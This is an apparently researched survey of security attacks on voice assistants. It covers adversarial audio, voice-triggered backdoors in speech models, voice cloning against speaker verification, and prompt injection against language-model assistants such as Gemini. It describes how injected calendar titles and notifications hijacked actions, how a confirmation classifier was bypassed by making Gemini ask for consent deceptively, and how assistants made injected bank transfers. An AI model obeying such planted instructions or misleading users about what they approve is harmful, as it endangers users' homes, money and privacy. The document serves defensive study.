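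*Whispering Under the Eaves* (2025) tested more recent phones, using sounds meant to protect privacy by spoiling the transcript of someone's speech. Played from a laptop, the sounds spoiled 93% of transcripts by Siri on an iPhone 13 Pro and 73% by Google Assistant on a Xiaomi phone, but fewer by Alexa. At 10 centimetres, Google Assistant failed every time. Carefully designed sounds played through the air can therefore still mislead a commercial assistant, but causing any error is much easier than producing a chosen command.

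Some of the older experiments attacked Google Now and Cortana, which Google and Microsoft have since retired. Adversarial examples can also stop working when the model changes. The Devil's Whisper recordings that fooled Siri in January 2019 no longer worked by July, apparently because Apple had updated it. Later groups have repeated the general method on newer versions of Siri, Google Assistant and Alexa, but with new recordings. None of the experiments above covers Alexa+, Gemini for Home or Siri AI. Somebody could probably build a working example for them, but success rates from 2020 can't be assumed to apply.

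### Reliability and concealment in 2026

In *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*, Protopopov (March 2026) tried to make a sound that was both reliable and inaudible. The attack had full access to the model, wav2vec 2.0. It simulated more than 700 rooms, each with a sofa and one curtained wall, and required the model to output the target text in all of them. It also imitated the limited range of a cheap loudspeaker and microphone, and shifted the clip slightly in time, because an attacker can't know where the recogniser's frames will begin.

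To conceal the change, Protopopov penalized any part of it that rose above the masking threshold, calculated as Schönherr's group had done. The penalty's weight started at zero and rose slightly each time the attack worked in every simulated room. A portable loudspeaker then played each finished clip ten times to a laptop. The table shows the results with no penalty and with the penalty at 15% of its intended final weight.

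| Simulation used | Exact matches, no penalty | Exact matches, with penalty | Wrong words, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0% | 40% | 9% |
| No loudspeaker or microphone | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| No time shifts | 0% | 10% | 24% |
| No rooms | 0% | 0% | 87% |

Room simulation clearly matters most, since the attack almost never works without it. Surprisingly, the concealment penalty made the attack more reliable. This may be because the clip with the penalty was optimised for longer, taking 11.5 hours to prepare rather than one. A fair comparison would have given both clips the same number of optimisation steps. With only ten plays, the difference between 40% and 20% could also easily be chance.

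The clips still sounded noisy, and making them quieter took too long because the number of steps grew exponentially with the penalty. Ten thousand steps took just over two days. The study doesn't report the playing distance and did not test listeners, so its results don't show how well such sounds would work in a home. They do suggest that a quiet and reliable attack over the air may not be easy to make, even with full access to the model.

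### How a speech model can be tampered with

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model during training and that a chosen trigger sets off. The attacker mixes ordinary recordings and their correct transcripts with recordings that contain the trigger, each paired with whatever text the attacker wants. Training reduces the loss on both together, so the model learns to handle both. A company that tests the model on ordinary speech will see good transcripts, because its test recordings don't contain the trigger.

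To tamper with a speech model, an attacker needs access to it before it reaches the product, perhaps through an insider, a compromised supplier or a corrupted training stage. Because so many companies adapt public recognisers, a tampered copy could end up in several products. Amazon or Apple would be a hard target because each controls most of its own training, but a small manufacturer that installs a downloaded recogniser unchanged is much more exposed.

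Earlier triggers were sounds that somebody had to add to the audio. *You Are the Trigger* (Krčo, Dodd and colleagues, 2026) lists ultrasonic tones, birdsong and footsteps among them. A device can block some of these by discarding everything that isn't speech. In October 2026, Krčo's group at Imperial College London removed the need for an added sound by making one person's natural voice the trigger, so the attacker doesn't have to do anything once the model is in use.

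### A backdoor for one voice

Transcription shouldn't depend on who is talking, but recognisers keep that information anyway. From the final layer of the part of OpenAI's Whisper that encodes sound, a simple classifier could tell the target from other people with about 98% accuracy. Krčo and colleagues first strengthened this signal by training the model to name the speaker as well as transcribe the words:

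L = L_transcription + 0.3 · L_speaker

In a second phase, the researchers trained the model to output the attacker's text when one person spoke and normal transcripts for everyone else. The main target was the actor Judi Dench. They trained the model on two minutes of real recordings and 18 minutes of cloned speech, then tested it on real recordings from other sessions. In the simplest attack, the model replaced whatever Dench said with "I am hacked". Besides Whisper, the researchers tampered with NVIDIA's Parakeet recogniser and two sizes of Qwen2.5-Omni, an audio-language model from Alibaba.

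| Model | Dench's clips replaced | Clips of other celebrities replaced | Clips in a public test set replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-medium | 90% | 1.7% | 0% |
| Parakeet | 97% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 77% | 3.8% | 26% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 92% | 3.8% | 19% |

Testing would probably reveal the tampering in the Qwen models, because they printed the attacker's phrase for about a fifth to a quarter of the clips in FLEURS, the public test set. Whisper never did this, but its share of wrong words on FLEURS rose from 6.7% to 13.2%, which a careful buyer might also notice.

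Dench was also an unusually easy target. The success rate on Whisper-medium was between 50% and 68% for four other actors and averaged about 65% over all five. Results varied a lot between training runs. Voices resembling the target's sometimes set off the backdoor by accident, in up to 11% of clips for Naomi Watts. Simulated noise and echoes reduced the rate for Dench only to 81% and 84%, while a simulated telephone line reduced it to 53%. The team did not play the recordings through a loudspeaker, but a real target would speak to the device directly.

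A phrase like "I am hacked" would alert anyone who read it. A subtler version added or removed a "not" in the transcript, reversing Dench's meaning. This worked on 35% of suitable clips, but on only 13% without the first training phase, which suggests that the model has to represent the speaker clearly before it can apply a rule to that person's words.

The most serious test connected the tampered recogniser to an assistant that could use a simulated bank. Whisper added a request for a $5,000 transfer to 93% of Dench's clips. When it did, Anthropic's Claude Haiku made the transfer 48% of the time and Claude Opus 82%, with OpenAI's GPT-4o in between. Overall, roughly 45% to 77% of all clips led to a transfer, depending on the model. The request arrived as part of the user's own message, so little marked it as suspicious. A bank that asked for confirmation on a separate screen would stop most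 such transfers, however the text got there.

The backdoor's main weakness is further training. When the researchers trained the tampered Whisper on clean speech, the backdoor's success rate fell to between 0% and 2.3% for the two voices they tested, even if the new recordings did not include the target. A manufacturer that adapts Whisper to its own product may therefore remove the backdoor without knowing it was there. The same treatment was less effective on Qwen, where training on one collection of speeches reduced the average success rate only from 46% to 32%. But the attacker in these tests had not tried to make the backdoor survive retraining, and one designed to do so may be harder to remove.

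The team did test an informed attacker against another defence, software that disguises the speaker's voice before the audio reaches the model. One method, which transcribes the speech and generates it again in a different voice, reduced the backdoor's success rate on Whisper to almost zero. When the attacker included disguised recordings in the training data, the rate rose again to 64% for one target and 53% for the other. It is unclear whether the model recognised the person through the disguise or had learned to react to disguised speech in general.

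### Defences against crafted sounds

Because adversarial changes are fragile, a device could check for them by altering the incoming sound slightly and seeing whether the transcript changes. For example, it could lower the sampling rate from 8,000 samples a second, which can hold frequencies up to 4,000 hertz, to 5,600, which can hold only those below 2,800. Speech usually remains understandable, but part of the attacker's change disappears.

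Yuan's group found that this reduction stopped all the songs fed in as files and 92% of those played in the room. Plain commands still worked 91% of the time, so a device that rejected every changed transcript would refuse about one genuine command in eleven. In the *Devil's Whisper* tests, the same reduction stopped 80% of attacks on IBM's service, and a slightly stronger one stopped them all. Neither group tested an attacker who knew about the defence, but the *Devil's Whisper* group expected such an attacker to get past it by including the lower rate in the optimisation. Carlini and Wagner had already got past MP3 compression in a similar way, though they had to make a louder change to the audio.

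Adding noise failed more clearly as a defense. It stopped the songs fed in as files but had little effect on those designed to be played aloud, because Yuan's group had already prepared these to withstand noise so that they would work in a room.

A device could also run two different recognisers and refuse to act when they disagree. This could block many attacks, since an example made for one model often fails on another, but an attacker who knows both recognisers may still fool them together. In a study of transfer between models, Yuan's group took ten songs that already fooled Kaldi and applied Carlini and Wagner's method until DeepSpeech also recognised the command. Kaldi still recognised it in all ten. The group tested only audio files, so fooling both recognisers through the air may be harder. A manufacturer would also have to pay for two recognisers and handle cases where they disagree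 over mumbled speech.

Adversarial training builds the attack into the training of the recogniser. For each recording x with transcript y, the program searches for the most damaging change within a size limit ε, and then adjusts the weights θ to get the transcript right anyway:

minimise over θ the average of max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} ℓ(f_θ(x + δ), y)

In principle, this training assumes a fully informed attacker, but in practice the search for each adversarial change has to be quick. At six hours a clip, the *Metamorph* method would need about 20 years on the same graphics card to prepare one change for each of the 28,539 recordings that Krčo's group used in their first phase. Newer chips are much faster, but developers still have to train on weaker attacks and hope that the protection extends to stronger ones. None of the groups that played sounds in a room tested them on a recogniser trained in this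 way, so their studies don't show whether the training protects against such sounds.

Randomised smoothing comes with a mathematical guarantee. The device makes many copies of the recording, adds different random noise to each, transcribes them all and takes the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the correct command wins with probability p_A and no other answer has a probability above p_B, then no change smaller than

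R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can alter the result, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. R measures the whole change, as the square root of the sum of its squared samples. The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows everything about the defence.

The guarantee covers only tiny changes. For a five-second command with 80,000 samples, noise at a tenth of the speech's amplitude, p_A of 99% and p_B of 1%, R is about 2.3σ. A change of that size, spread evenly over the samples, is 0.08% of the speech's amplitude, or 62 decibels below it. The sounds that worked in rooms were only about 1 to 16 decibels below their carriers. Smoothing may still stop some of them, but the guarantee doesn't cover changes that large, and the room experiments didn't test smoothing.

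Purification is meant to clean the recording before it reaches the recogniser. A generative model trained on ordinary speech adds some noise and then reconstructs the most plausible clean speech, ideally without the attacker's change. An informed attacker can include the purifier in the optimisation and average over its random results, just as an attacker can average over different rooms. None of the room experiments tested this either. The nearest evidence comes from the voice-disguising software, which also rebuilt the speech from scratch and worked well until the attacker trained against it. Sounds designed for rooms pose a further problem, because the more closely a hidden command resembles real speech, the more likely the purifier is to keep it.

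## Recognising the speaker, and cloned voices

Some requests, such as "read my messages" or "order more coffee", should work only for particular people. A device can enforce this with speaker verification, which should reject a stranger's command however clear it is. To get past the check, an attacker needs a sound that a neural network accepts as the right person's voice.

### How a device recognises a voice

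Speaker recognition begins with enrolment, when a person supplies some speech. *Hello, It's Me* (Wenger, Bronckers and colleagues, 2021) reports that Microsoft's Azure service then needed 20 seconds of it. A neural network turns the recording into a voice embedding, a list of typically a few hundred numbers that describes how the voice sounds. Developers train the network on many speakers so that clips of the same person give more similar embeddings than clips of different people. Speech recognisers pick up some of the same information, which made the backdoor triggered by one voice possible. The system stores the embedding, e.

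When somebody speaks later, the network computes a new embedding, v. Hwang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scores Know Bob's Voice*, describe the usual way of comparing the two, cosine similarity:

s = (e · v) / (‖e‖ · ‖v‖)

The score s is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The system accepts the speaker if s reaches a threshold τ.

A similarity score means little without the system's threshold, because developers choose the threshold to suit each network. A score of 0.5 might pass easily on one system and fail on another.

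Some systems are text-dependent, meaning the person has to repeat a set phrase, while others accept any words. A shared smart speaker has to identify which of several enrolled people is talking, or decide that none of them is, which goes beyond verifying one person.

### Moving the threshold in a family of four

A false rejection happens when the system turns away the right person, and a false acceptance happens when it lets in the wrong one. Raising the threshold causes more false rejections and fewer false acceptances. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the two rates are equal. It's a convenient single number for comparing systems, but a manufacturer can choose a different threshold.

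Suppose each member of a family of four asks a smart speaker for their own messages 20 times a week. The device compares every request with the mother's stored voice. Her requests score 0.70 on average and everyone else's score 0.30. Both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.10. These invented figures give an equal error rate of 2.3%.

| Threshold | False rejection rate | False acceptance rate | Mother turned away | Someone else accepted as her |
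|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.1% | 16% | once in 37 weeks | 9 or 10 times a week |
| 0.50 | 2.3% | 2.3% | once in two weeks | 1 or 2 times a week |
| 0.60 | 16% | 0.1% | 3 times a week | once in 12 weeks |
| 0.67 | 38% | 0.01% | 7 or 8 times a week | once in three years |

The last row has the false acceptance rate that a strict security application might want, and the mother would probably stop using the feature.

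Relatives often sound alike, which makes false acceptances more likely. If her daughter's scores averaged 0.45 instead of 0.30, then at a threshold of 0.50 the system would accept the daughter as her mother 31% of the time, or about six times a week. An equal error rate measured on unrelated people would not reflect this. If the daughter has also enrolled, the device can avoid many of these mistakes by choosing the enrolled person with the highest score, since her voice usually matches her own recording better than her mother's.

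### What Amazon, Google and Apple use it for

Amazon makes Alexa's voice ID sound like a security control to customers, but warns developers not to treat it as one. *What Is Alexa Voice ID?* lists personal messages, calendars, reminders, music and a limit on shopping among its uses. According to *Manage an Alexa Voice ID for Purchases with Alexa*, that limit "ensures that only recognized household members place orders", though it doesn't cover digital purchases such as Kindle books. *Add Personalization to Your Alexa Skill*, written for developers of Alexa apps, warns that "Personalization isn't authentication" and that they can't rely on it when they need to know who somebody is.

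Alexa gives each app a confidence level for the speaker's identity. Amazon's *Add PIN Confirmation to Alexa Skills* reserves the top level, 400, for people who have also given a PIN. Amazon's *Security Testing for Connected Vehicles* requires an app that unlocks a car to ask for a PIN or a one-time password. In 2018 Nikko Strom, an Amazon scientist, told GeekWire that voiceprints "are not safe enough for large, important transactions". He said customers could use their voice in place of a PIN when shopping, but Amazon would send them a message so that they could cancel the order.

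A device's response to a voice it doesn't recognise matters as much as how well it recognises voices. In one of Amazon's examples for developers, a guest named Mary orders a ride on her hosts' speaker. Alexa doesn't recognise her, so the ride-hailing app books the ride on the account of John, who owns the device. A stranger could do the same without imitating anyone, because the voice check here only decides which account to use. The app's developer could prevent this by requiring a PIN.

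Google's speakers are stricter about personal information. With Voice Match on, they treat an unrecognised voice as a guest and withhold personal results such as calendar entries, according to Google's *Turn on voice recognition with Voice Match*. If nobody has turned it on and the person who set up the device allows personal results, anyone can get them. Google's *Set up and manage Voice Match for your home or devices*, which covers Gemini for Home, presents the feature as personalisation, mostly of music and video. An older Google help page warned that "A voice that sounds like yours might be able to access your personal results", but the newer version omits this warning.

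Google has nevertheless let people approve purchases and unlock phones by voice. Google's *Set your payment & delivery info* lists Voice Match as one way to approve purchases through Google Assistant, alongside a password, fingerprint or face. GearBrain quotes Google's warning during set-up that "someone with a similar voice or recording may be able to confirm purchases". Android phones could once be unlocked by voice too, with a similar warning. 9to5Google's *Google might be planning to remove & replace Android voice unlock* reports that Google dropped the option from the Pixel 3, and Android Authority reports that Google then dropped it from every Android phone. A matching voice could still bring up emails and contacts on a locked phone, but the owner had to unlock it in the usual way to buy something or send a message.

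On Apple's HomePod, voice recognition gives access to messages, calls and calendars, and people need it to control what Apple calls secure accessories, such as door locks. According to Apple's *Set up voice recognition on HomePod or HomePod mini*, for some requests the HomePod also sends a notification to the person's iPhone, where they have to confirm who they are. When Siri can't clearly identify who is speaking, it may ask, and the person can answer with their name. GearBrain pointed out that somebody could give another person's name.

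Amazon and Google both admit that a voice is weak proof of identity, and Apple supplements it with the phone for some requests. All three still use voice recognition to protect something an attacker might want. Amazon's *Set Up Lock Screen Security with Alexa* describes an unusual case, a setting on Alexa smart glasses that blocks personal responses while the wearer's phone is locked but still gives a recognised voice responses about smart-home devices. The setting isn't available with Alexa+.

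### Replayed recordings

The simplest way to pass as someone else is to play a recording of them. *Privacy-preserving and Privacy-attacking Approaches for Speech and Audio* (Liu, Kapadia and Williamson, 2023) calls this the most common form of impersonation. An attacker can take speech from the victim's social media, or phone the victim and get them to say a particular phrase.

Speaker verification can do little about replay, because the recorded voice is the user's own. The embedding changes only as much as the loudspeaker and the room distort the sound. The harder part for the attacker is recording the right words. A visitor could easily record someone saying "Alexa, turn off the lights", but might wait a long time for "Alexa, unlock the front door".

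A text-dependent system makes this harder only if the phrase changes. According to Wenger and colleagues, the messaging app WeChat had users log in by reading out the same eight-digit number every time, so one good recording would have contained everything an attacker needed. WeChat did limit users to six voice logins a day before asking for a password.

### Cloned voices

Voice cloning lets an attacker choose the words. A text-to-speech system reads out any text in the victim's voice, while voice conversion makes the attacker's own speech sound like the victim's. Both usually work from an embedding of the victim's voice, much like the one a verifier stores, which helps explain why cloned speech scores well with the verifier.

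Wenger's group at the University of Chicago tested two free cloning tools from 2018 and 2019 on 90 speakers. One needed only five seconds of the victim's speech. Within a handful of attempts, the clones passed as 60% of the speakers on Azure, WeChat and Alexa. At the time, Alexa used voice profiles to control access to features such as email and calendars.

People did no better than the machines with unfamiliar voices. In a survey of 200 people, participants could tell a clone from the real speaker about half the time, no better than guessing, but almost 80% of the time when they knew the voice. A family member might therefore notice something odd about a cloned command, but a guest or a neighbour probably wouldn't. An attacker could also send the clone by ultrasound, so that nobody heard it.

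Cloning tools have improved a great deal since then. In *When Fine-Tuning is Not Enough* (2025), researchers cloned voices from various amounts of speech, in one case a single sentence, and all the clones scored above 0.70 on a verification model. *SafeSpeech* (2025) reports a similarity of 0.885 for F5-TTS, a tool that copies a voice from a short sample without further training. In *E2E-VGuard* (2025), clones made with services from ByteDance, Alibaba and MiniMax averaged 0.689. These scores come from different tests and may not use the same scale, so they don't show which tool is best or how many clones would have passed a given check.

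Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*, counted how often cloned voices passed verification. They trained three open-source voice-cloning tools on 20 minutes of speech from each of 50 Mandarin speakers, then tested the clones on a verifier with a strict threshold, meant to accept a stranger's real voice only once in 10,000 attempts.

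| Cloning tool | Speech the tool usually needs | Training time | Clones accepted | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bert-VITS2 | 1–5 minutes | about 2 hours | 83% | 0.68 |
| GPT-SoVITS | 0.5–2 minutes | about 10 minutes | 56% | 0.60 |
| RVC (voice conversion) | 10–30 minutes | about 2 hours | 43% | 0.56 |

A threshold that keeps out almost every stranger thus let in about 61% of the clones overall. An attacker can also try again. If each GPT-SoVITS clip had an independent 56% chance, at least one of three would pass 91% of the time. (They aren't really independent, because a poor copy of a voice is likely to fail repeatedly.)

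Although the abstract refers to commercial verification systems, Hong's group trained the verifier themselves and gave it audio files. The clones were also made from 20 minutes of clean speech, which is far more than most people have left on a stranger's phone, though many have posted that much online. The results don't show how often Alexa or Siri would accept a clone made from ten seconds of speech and played across a kitchen. Wenger's figure for Alexa is from 2021, and both the cloning tools and Amazon's verifier have probably improved since.

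One defence tries to make a voice hard to clone. *SafeSpeech* and *E2E-VGuard* add a small calculated disturbance to a recording before its owner publishes it, in effect an adversarial example aimed at the cloning tool. This reduced the similarity of F5-TTS's clones to the original voice from 0.885 to 0.094, and that of the three commercial services' clones from 0.689 to 0.203. It can't protect recordings that are already online or speech that somebody records in person. Wenger's group tested two earlier defences, one meant to prevent cloning and one to detect it, and found both inadequate.

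### FakeBob and attacks that need no recording

An attacker who has never heard the victim can still pass a voice check if they can see the verifier's scores. FakeBob, an adversarial audio attack described by Hwang and colleagues, starts with a recording of someone else and changes it until the verifier accepts it as the victim. The altered recording should still sound like the original speaker to a person.

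FakeBob can't see inside the verifier, so it estimates which changes would help. It adds small random disturbances u₁ to uₙ to the recording x, gets a score for each version, and combines them into an approximate gradient:

g ≈ (1 / nσ) · Σ_i s(x + σu_i) · u_i

Here σ is the size of the disturbances. Disturbances that raise the score get more weight in the sum, so g points roughly towards the victim's voice. FakeBob moves the recording a little in that direction and repeats. A five-second clip has 80,000 samples that could change, so the estimates are poor and the attack needs at least 10,000 scores. At three seconds per attempt, that would take more than eight hours.

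Hwang's group needed far fewer queries because they searched through voices instead of sound samples. They trained a network to turn an embedding back into speech, the reverse of what the verifier does, so the attacker has to find only the few hundred numbers in the embedding. Each score measures how far the enrolled voice lies in one known direction, and 50 scores were enough to produce speech that the verifier accepted up to 91.65% of the time. With the same network, a gradient method like FakeBob's needed about 500 scores. FakeBob itself needs more queries partly because it must also keep the sound close to the original recording. In comparisons without that requirement, the new method needed about a tenth as many queries on average.

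The number of queries matters because most systems could limit them. WeChat allows six attempts a day, so 10,000 queries would take four and a half years, while 50 would take nine days. The attack also needs exact scores. Hwang and colleagues note that Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud services provide scores to their business customers, that some apps pass scores along while showing the user only a yes or no, and that someone who controls a phone may be able to read them from its memory. A home speaker gives an attacker far less information. Even Alexa's apps receive only a coarse confidence level, such as 300 or 400.

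Attackers can also alter a voice without software. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) lists a 2023 experiment in which people spoke through plastic pipes to change how they sounded. A speaker identification system mistook them for the person they had chosen to impersonate 60% of the time. The attacker has to bring a pipe, but the attack doesn't use a loudspeaker, which matters for the next defence.

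### Telling a person from a loudspeaker

Liveness detection tests whether a sound came from a live person or a loudspeaker. It does not identify the speaker, so manufacturers would use it alongside speaker verification. Xu and colleagues class it as a defence for the whole voice system, while adversarial training protects only one stage. In principle it could stop replayed recordings, cloned voices, commands hidden in music and television advertisements, since all of these come from a loudspeaker.

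Void, one of the better-known detectors, distinguishes live voices from loudspeakers by how a sound's power is spread over its frequencies. A live voice has most of its power at low frequencies, which small loudspeakers reproduce badly. The method takes little computing power, so a cheap device could run it. A better loudspeaker should be harder to detect because its balance of frequencies is more natural.

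Other countermeasures look for traces of synthesis, such as unnatural jumps in the phase of the sound, and can work on audio from a file or a telephone line. Researchers compare them in public contests called ASVspoof, in which every team tests its detector on the same recordings. The latest, ASVspoof 5, used speech and attacks gathered from many contributors and was the first to include adversarial changes.

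Detectors tend to do well on the kinds of fake speech they were trained on and much worse on others. Hong's group trained one on the output of their three cloning tools. It combined XLS-R, a large model already trained on 436,000 hours of speech in many languages, with a detector called AASIST.

| Test | Equal error rate |
|---|---|
| New speakers, same cloning tools | 0.83% |
| The same, with background noise | 16.24% |
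| The same noise, after training with noise | 2.55% |
| English recordings from ASVspoof 2021 | 3.48% and 4.59% |
| Eight unfamiliar speech generators | 24.84% |

For a household that makes 20 genuine requests a day, an error rate of 0.83% means one wrong rejection about every six days. A rate of 24.84% would mean about five a day, and about a quarter of the fakes would get through. The last test used only 326 clips, so the exact figure is uncertain, but the difference is far too large to be chance.

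Training with noise fixed most of the problem with noisy audio, and moving from Mandarin to English harmed detection fairly little. Unfamiliar voice generators are a harder problem because developers can't train a detector on a tool that doesn't exist yet. Hong and colleagues found that many of the errors involved newer systems that imitate breathing and natural rhythm and lack the flaws the detector had learned to detect. They report that new generators appear every month, while retraining a detector takes months or years.

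Liveness detection may stay effective for longer, since a new cloning tool doesn't change the loudspeaker that plays the clone. But it would accept a person speaking through a pipe, because that person is alive and in the room.

### The cost of strict checks

Strict voice checks cause the most problems for people whose voices are hard for the system to recognise. GearBrain quotes Apple as admitting that Siri "might have trouble telling the difference between children or people with similar voices". Raising the match threshold would lock children out of their own music and reminders, while lowering it would let them into each other's accounts or a parent's.

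Voices also change. A cold can alter a voice for a week, and a teenager's may change permanently. If an illness lowered the mother's average score in the earlier example from 0.70 to 0.55, a system with a threshold of 0.50 would reject her 31% of the time instead of 2.3%. Google offers retraining for this, but someone who is hoarse for a few days is unlikely to bother. Voice models also expire after 12 months without use, according to Google's page on account settings. This removes some out-of-date models, but an occasional user may have to enrol again.

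People with impaired speech may face the same problem every day. If someone's speech varies from hour to hour, for example because of Parkinson's disease, their scores would vary more too, and no single threshold would suit them. A liveness check that rejects loudspeakers could completely exclude people who can't speak and use a device that speaks for them. Yet people with limited movement may depend on voice control for lights and doors more than anyone else in the house.

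Guests have no enrolled voice. HomePod lets them play music, set timers and ask about the weather, but keeps personal requests for enrolled people. Both Apple and Google limit a home to six recognised voices, which a large family can exceed. Using stricter checks for requests that could do more harm avoids some of these problems, because a wrong guess about who asked for a song hardly matters. For a purchase or a door lock, a prompt on the owner's phone works even if a cold has changed their voice. However, the owner needs to have the phone within reach and be able to use it.

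## Assistants built on language models, and the actions they can take

Speaker verification checks whose voice gave a command, so it can't help when the instruction comes from a calendar entry, a text message or an app that the owner has opened. Older assistants did little with such material except read it aloud, but assistants built on language models interpret it and sometimes act on it.

### Voice apps from other companies

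Outside developers have long been able to extend Alexa with skills, which users open by saying the skill's name. If Alexa mishears the name, it may open the wrong skill. Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Skill Squatting Attacks on Amazon Alexa*, studied 11,460 recordings of spoken English words and found that Alexa repeatedly misheard some words in the same way, for instance "coal" as "call". In an attack called skill squatting, an attacker could give a malicious skill the name that Alexa was likely to hear when a user asked for a legitimate one. On a speaker without a screen, the user sees no logo or company name that might reveal the switch.

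Amazon reviews skills before publishing them, but Lentzsch and colleagues (2021), in *Hey Alexa, is this Skill Safe?*, found ways around the review. They could publish a skill under any company's name. They could also change what it did after approval, because the code ran on the developer's own server. Across 90,194 skills, they found no substantial abuse of skill squatting.

An assistant that picks a service from the meaning of a request, instead of from an exact name, should be harder to fool with similar-sounding names. Review is still a problem for any assistant that sends requests to another company's server, since that company can change its software after it has been reviewed. The user may also know even less about who is answering.

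### From a list of intents to a plan

A traditional assistant has a fixed list of intents, the kinds of request its developers have written code for. If someone asks for the day's appointments, the code for that intent fetches the titles and sends them to the speech synthesiser. If an appointment is called "open the window", the assistant reads the title aloud but does not act on it.

A language model produces answers and actions in the same way, one piece of text at a time, by estimating

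P(next piece | developer's instructions, conversation so far, material from tools)

A tool is a function, such as listing events or switching a device on or off. The model writes a request for a tool in a set format, and ordinary software runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input text.

Suppose someone says "if I'm working from home on Thursday, turn the heating on at eight". The model gets Thursday's events from the calendar tool, then uses the result to determine whether to call the heating tool. No developer had to write code for that combination. The calendar has to influence the action for such requests to work, but event titles reach the model as text, just like the user's words. Training teaches the model to treat the two differently, but no hard boundary forces it to, and prompt injection exploits this.

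In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) examined Google's Gemini as it worked in early 2025. A central model, the orchestrator, planned the steps and gave each one to an agent for a single service, such as Calendar, Gmail or Google Home. Google let only the orchestrator start an agent and kept each agent's working material private. But an agent had to send its answer back to the orchestrator, and the answer to "what's on this week?" included the titles of the events.

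### A calendar invitation that controls a home

Nassi's group wrote plain-English instructions into the title of a calendar invitation. When the user asked about the week's events, the Calendar agent returned the title and the orchestrator mistook part of it for a genuine instruction. The instruction was to wait until the user said something like "thanks" and then use Google Home. The delay bypassed a safeguard that stopped an injected instruction from starting another agent immediately. Johann Rehberger, an independent security researcher, had demonstrated this trick against Gemini earlier.

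WIRED's *Hackers Hijacked Google's Gemini AI With a Poisoned Calendar Invite* (2025) describes the result in a Tel Aviv flat, where the lights went out, a boiler came on and the shutters over four windows rolled up. The paper describes raising the shutters as opening the windows and rates it as a critical risk, because someone outside could then photograph the user at home. It also warns that a burglar could climb in. Raised shutters alone would help a burglar less than open windows would, though other homes do have motorised windows.

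Other versions deleted an appointment, started a Zoom call that showed the user on video, or sent the titles of the user's meetings to an outside website. The paper counts 14 attacks, but one comes from an earlier blog post by Rehberger, and it describes another, a worm that would spread by email, only as a possibility.

The attacker needs the victim's email address, and the victim's calendar must be set to show invitations before they are accepted. Google's Andy Wen told WIRED that the researchers had changed the default setting. The researchers replied that some of the attacks had worked through email subjects or document titles instead. The victim then has to ask Gemini about the calendar, say one of the expected words and own a connected device of the right kind. The attacks that opened other apps worked only on Android.

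Even then, asking about the calendar isn't guaranteed to trigger the attack, according to *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), which analyses the Zoom version. Nassi's group filmed demonstrations on their own accounts and did not publish success rates. Still, asking for the day's events and saying thanks is ordinary behaviour, and an attacker can send the same invitation to a thousand people with hardly more effort than to one.

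The group reported the attacks to Google in February 2025 and published them in August. By then Google had added requests for confirmation before sensitive actions, stricter handling of web links, and a separate classifier model that tries to recognise malicious instructions. Google said it had tested these defences by rerunning the original attacks and many variations.

Wen also said that nobody had exploited these flaws maliciously and that prompt injection in the real world was "exceedingly rare". Google is in a good position to know, since it can search its own systems for suspicious text, but it gave no figures and would miss attacks it had not learned to recognise. The statement is also more than a year old.

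### A "yes" to the wrong question

One of the three researchers, Or Yair of the security company SafeBreach, soon found a way past the new defences. SafeBreach published his account as *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026). This time the instructions arrived in a message, which could come through any app that puts notifications on an Android phone, including WhatsApp, Slack and ordinary text messages. The victim only had to ask Gemini to read out the notifications. The phone didn't need to have a malicious app on it, as The Hacker News (2026) points out.

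Google had blocked the delayed trigger, and Gemini refused every time Yair tried it. By trial and error, he worked out that the check probably used Gemini's last sentence and the user's reply, and allowed an action if the reply made sense as permission. If Gemini's last sentence was "do you want to open the window?" and the user said "yes", the window opened.

Yair therefore made Gemini ask for permission in ways the user would not understand. In one version, Gemini asked in a foreign language, then asked a harmless question in English. In another, it showed the request as text on the screen without reading it aloud, and asked something else by voice. The user said "yes" to the question they had understood, and the system counted it as consent to the other one.

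In this way, a message could make Gemini operate devices in the home or store a false fact in its long-term memory, which the calendar attack had failed to do. It could also set up a task that read the user's recent messages every evening. Even without this trick, a message could make Gemini announce an invented message from a real contact, and the attacker could do this knowing none of the contacts' names. A driver who hears that their manager wants a document uploaded has little reason to doubt it.

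SafeBreach partly staged the demonstration in which Gemini started a Zoom call. Gemini had to open a link on a website that Google considered safe and that redirected to Zoom. SafeBreach set up its test phone so that the company's address led to a local computer, and says the real website never redirected anyone. A real attacker would have needed a site with a clean record, which SafeBreach thinks is easy to get.

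Yair reported the problem on 17 August 2025, the same month that the calendar attacks became public. Google confirmed on 14 November that an improved classifier stopped the attacks, so the published versions should no longer work. A classifier reduces the number of attacks that get through, but it does not limit what a successful attack can do. SafeBreach argues that the weakness will return in other forms as long as one model receives both its instructions and outside material. The company sells security services and so benefits from alarm, but two successful rounds of attacks on the same assistant within a year support its argument.

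### Instructions hidden in a recording

An audio-language model can take instructions from sound as well as from text. People give these models recordings to transcribe, meetings to summarise and songs to identify. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents AudioHijack, a method of altering a recording so that the model does what the attacker wants, whatever the user has asked.

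It is a relative of the adversarial audio that fools speech recognisers, but the target is the assistant's response instead of a transcript. For instance, the attacker may want the model to write a request for its email tool, which the surrounding software would then carry out. The attacker searches for an altered clip x̂ that minimises

average over requests c of ℓ(M(x̂, c), r) + α · ‖x̂ − x ∗ h‖ + β · max(κ − W, 0)

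In the first term, M(x̂, c) is the model's output when it receives the clip x̂ with the user's request c, and r is the response that the attacker wants. The attacker can't know the request in advance, so they optimise the clip for many requests at once. On one model, clips tuned to a single request worked with 18% to 65% of other requests, while clips tuned to many worked more than 77% of the time.

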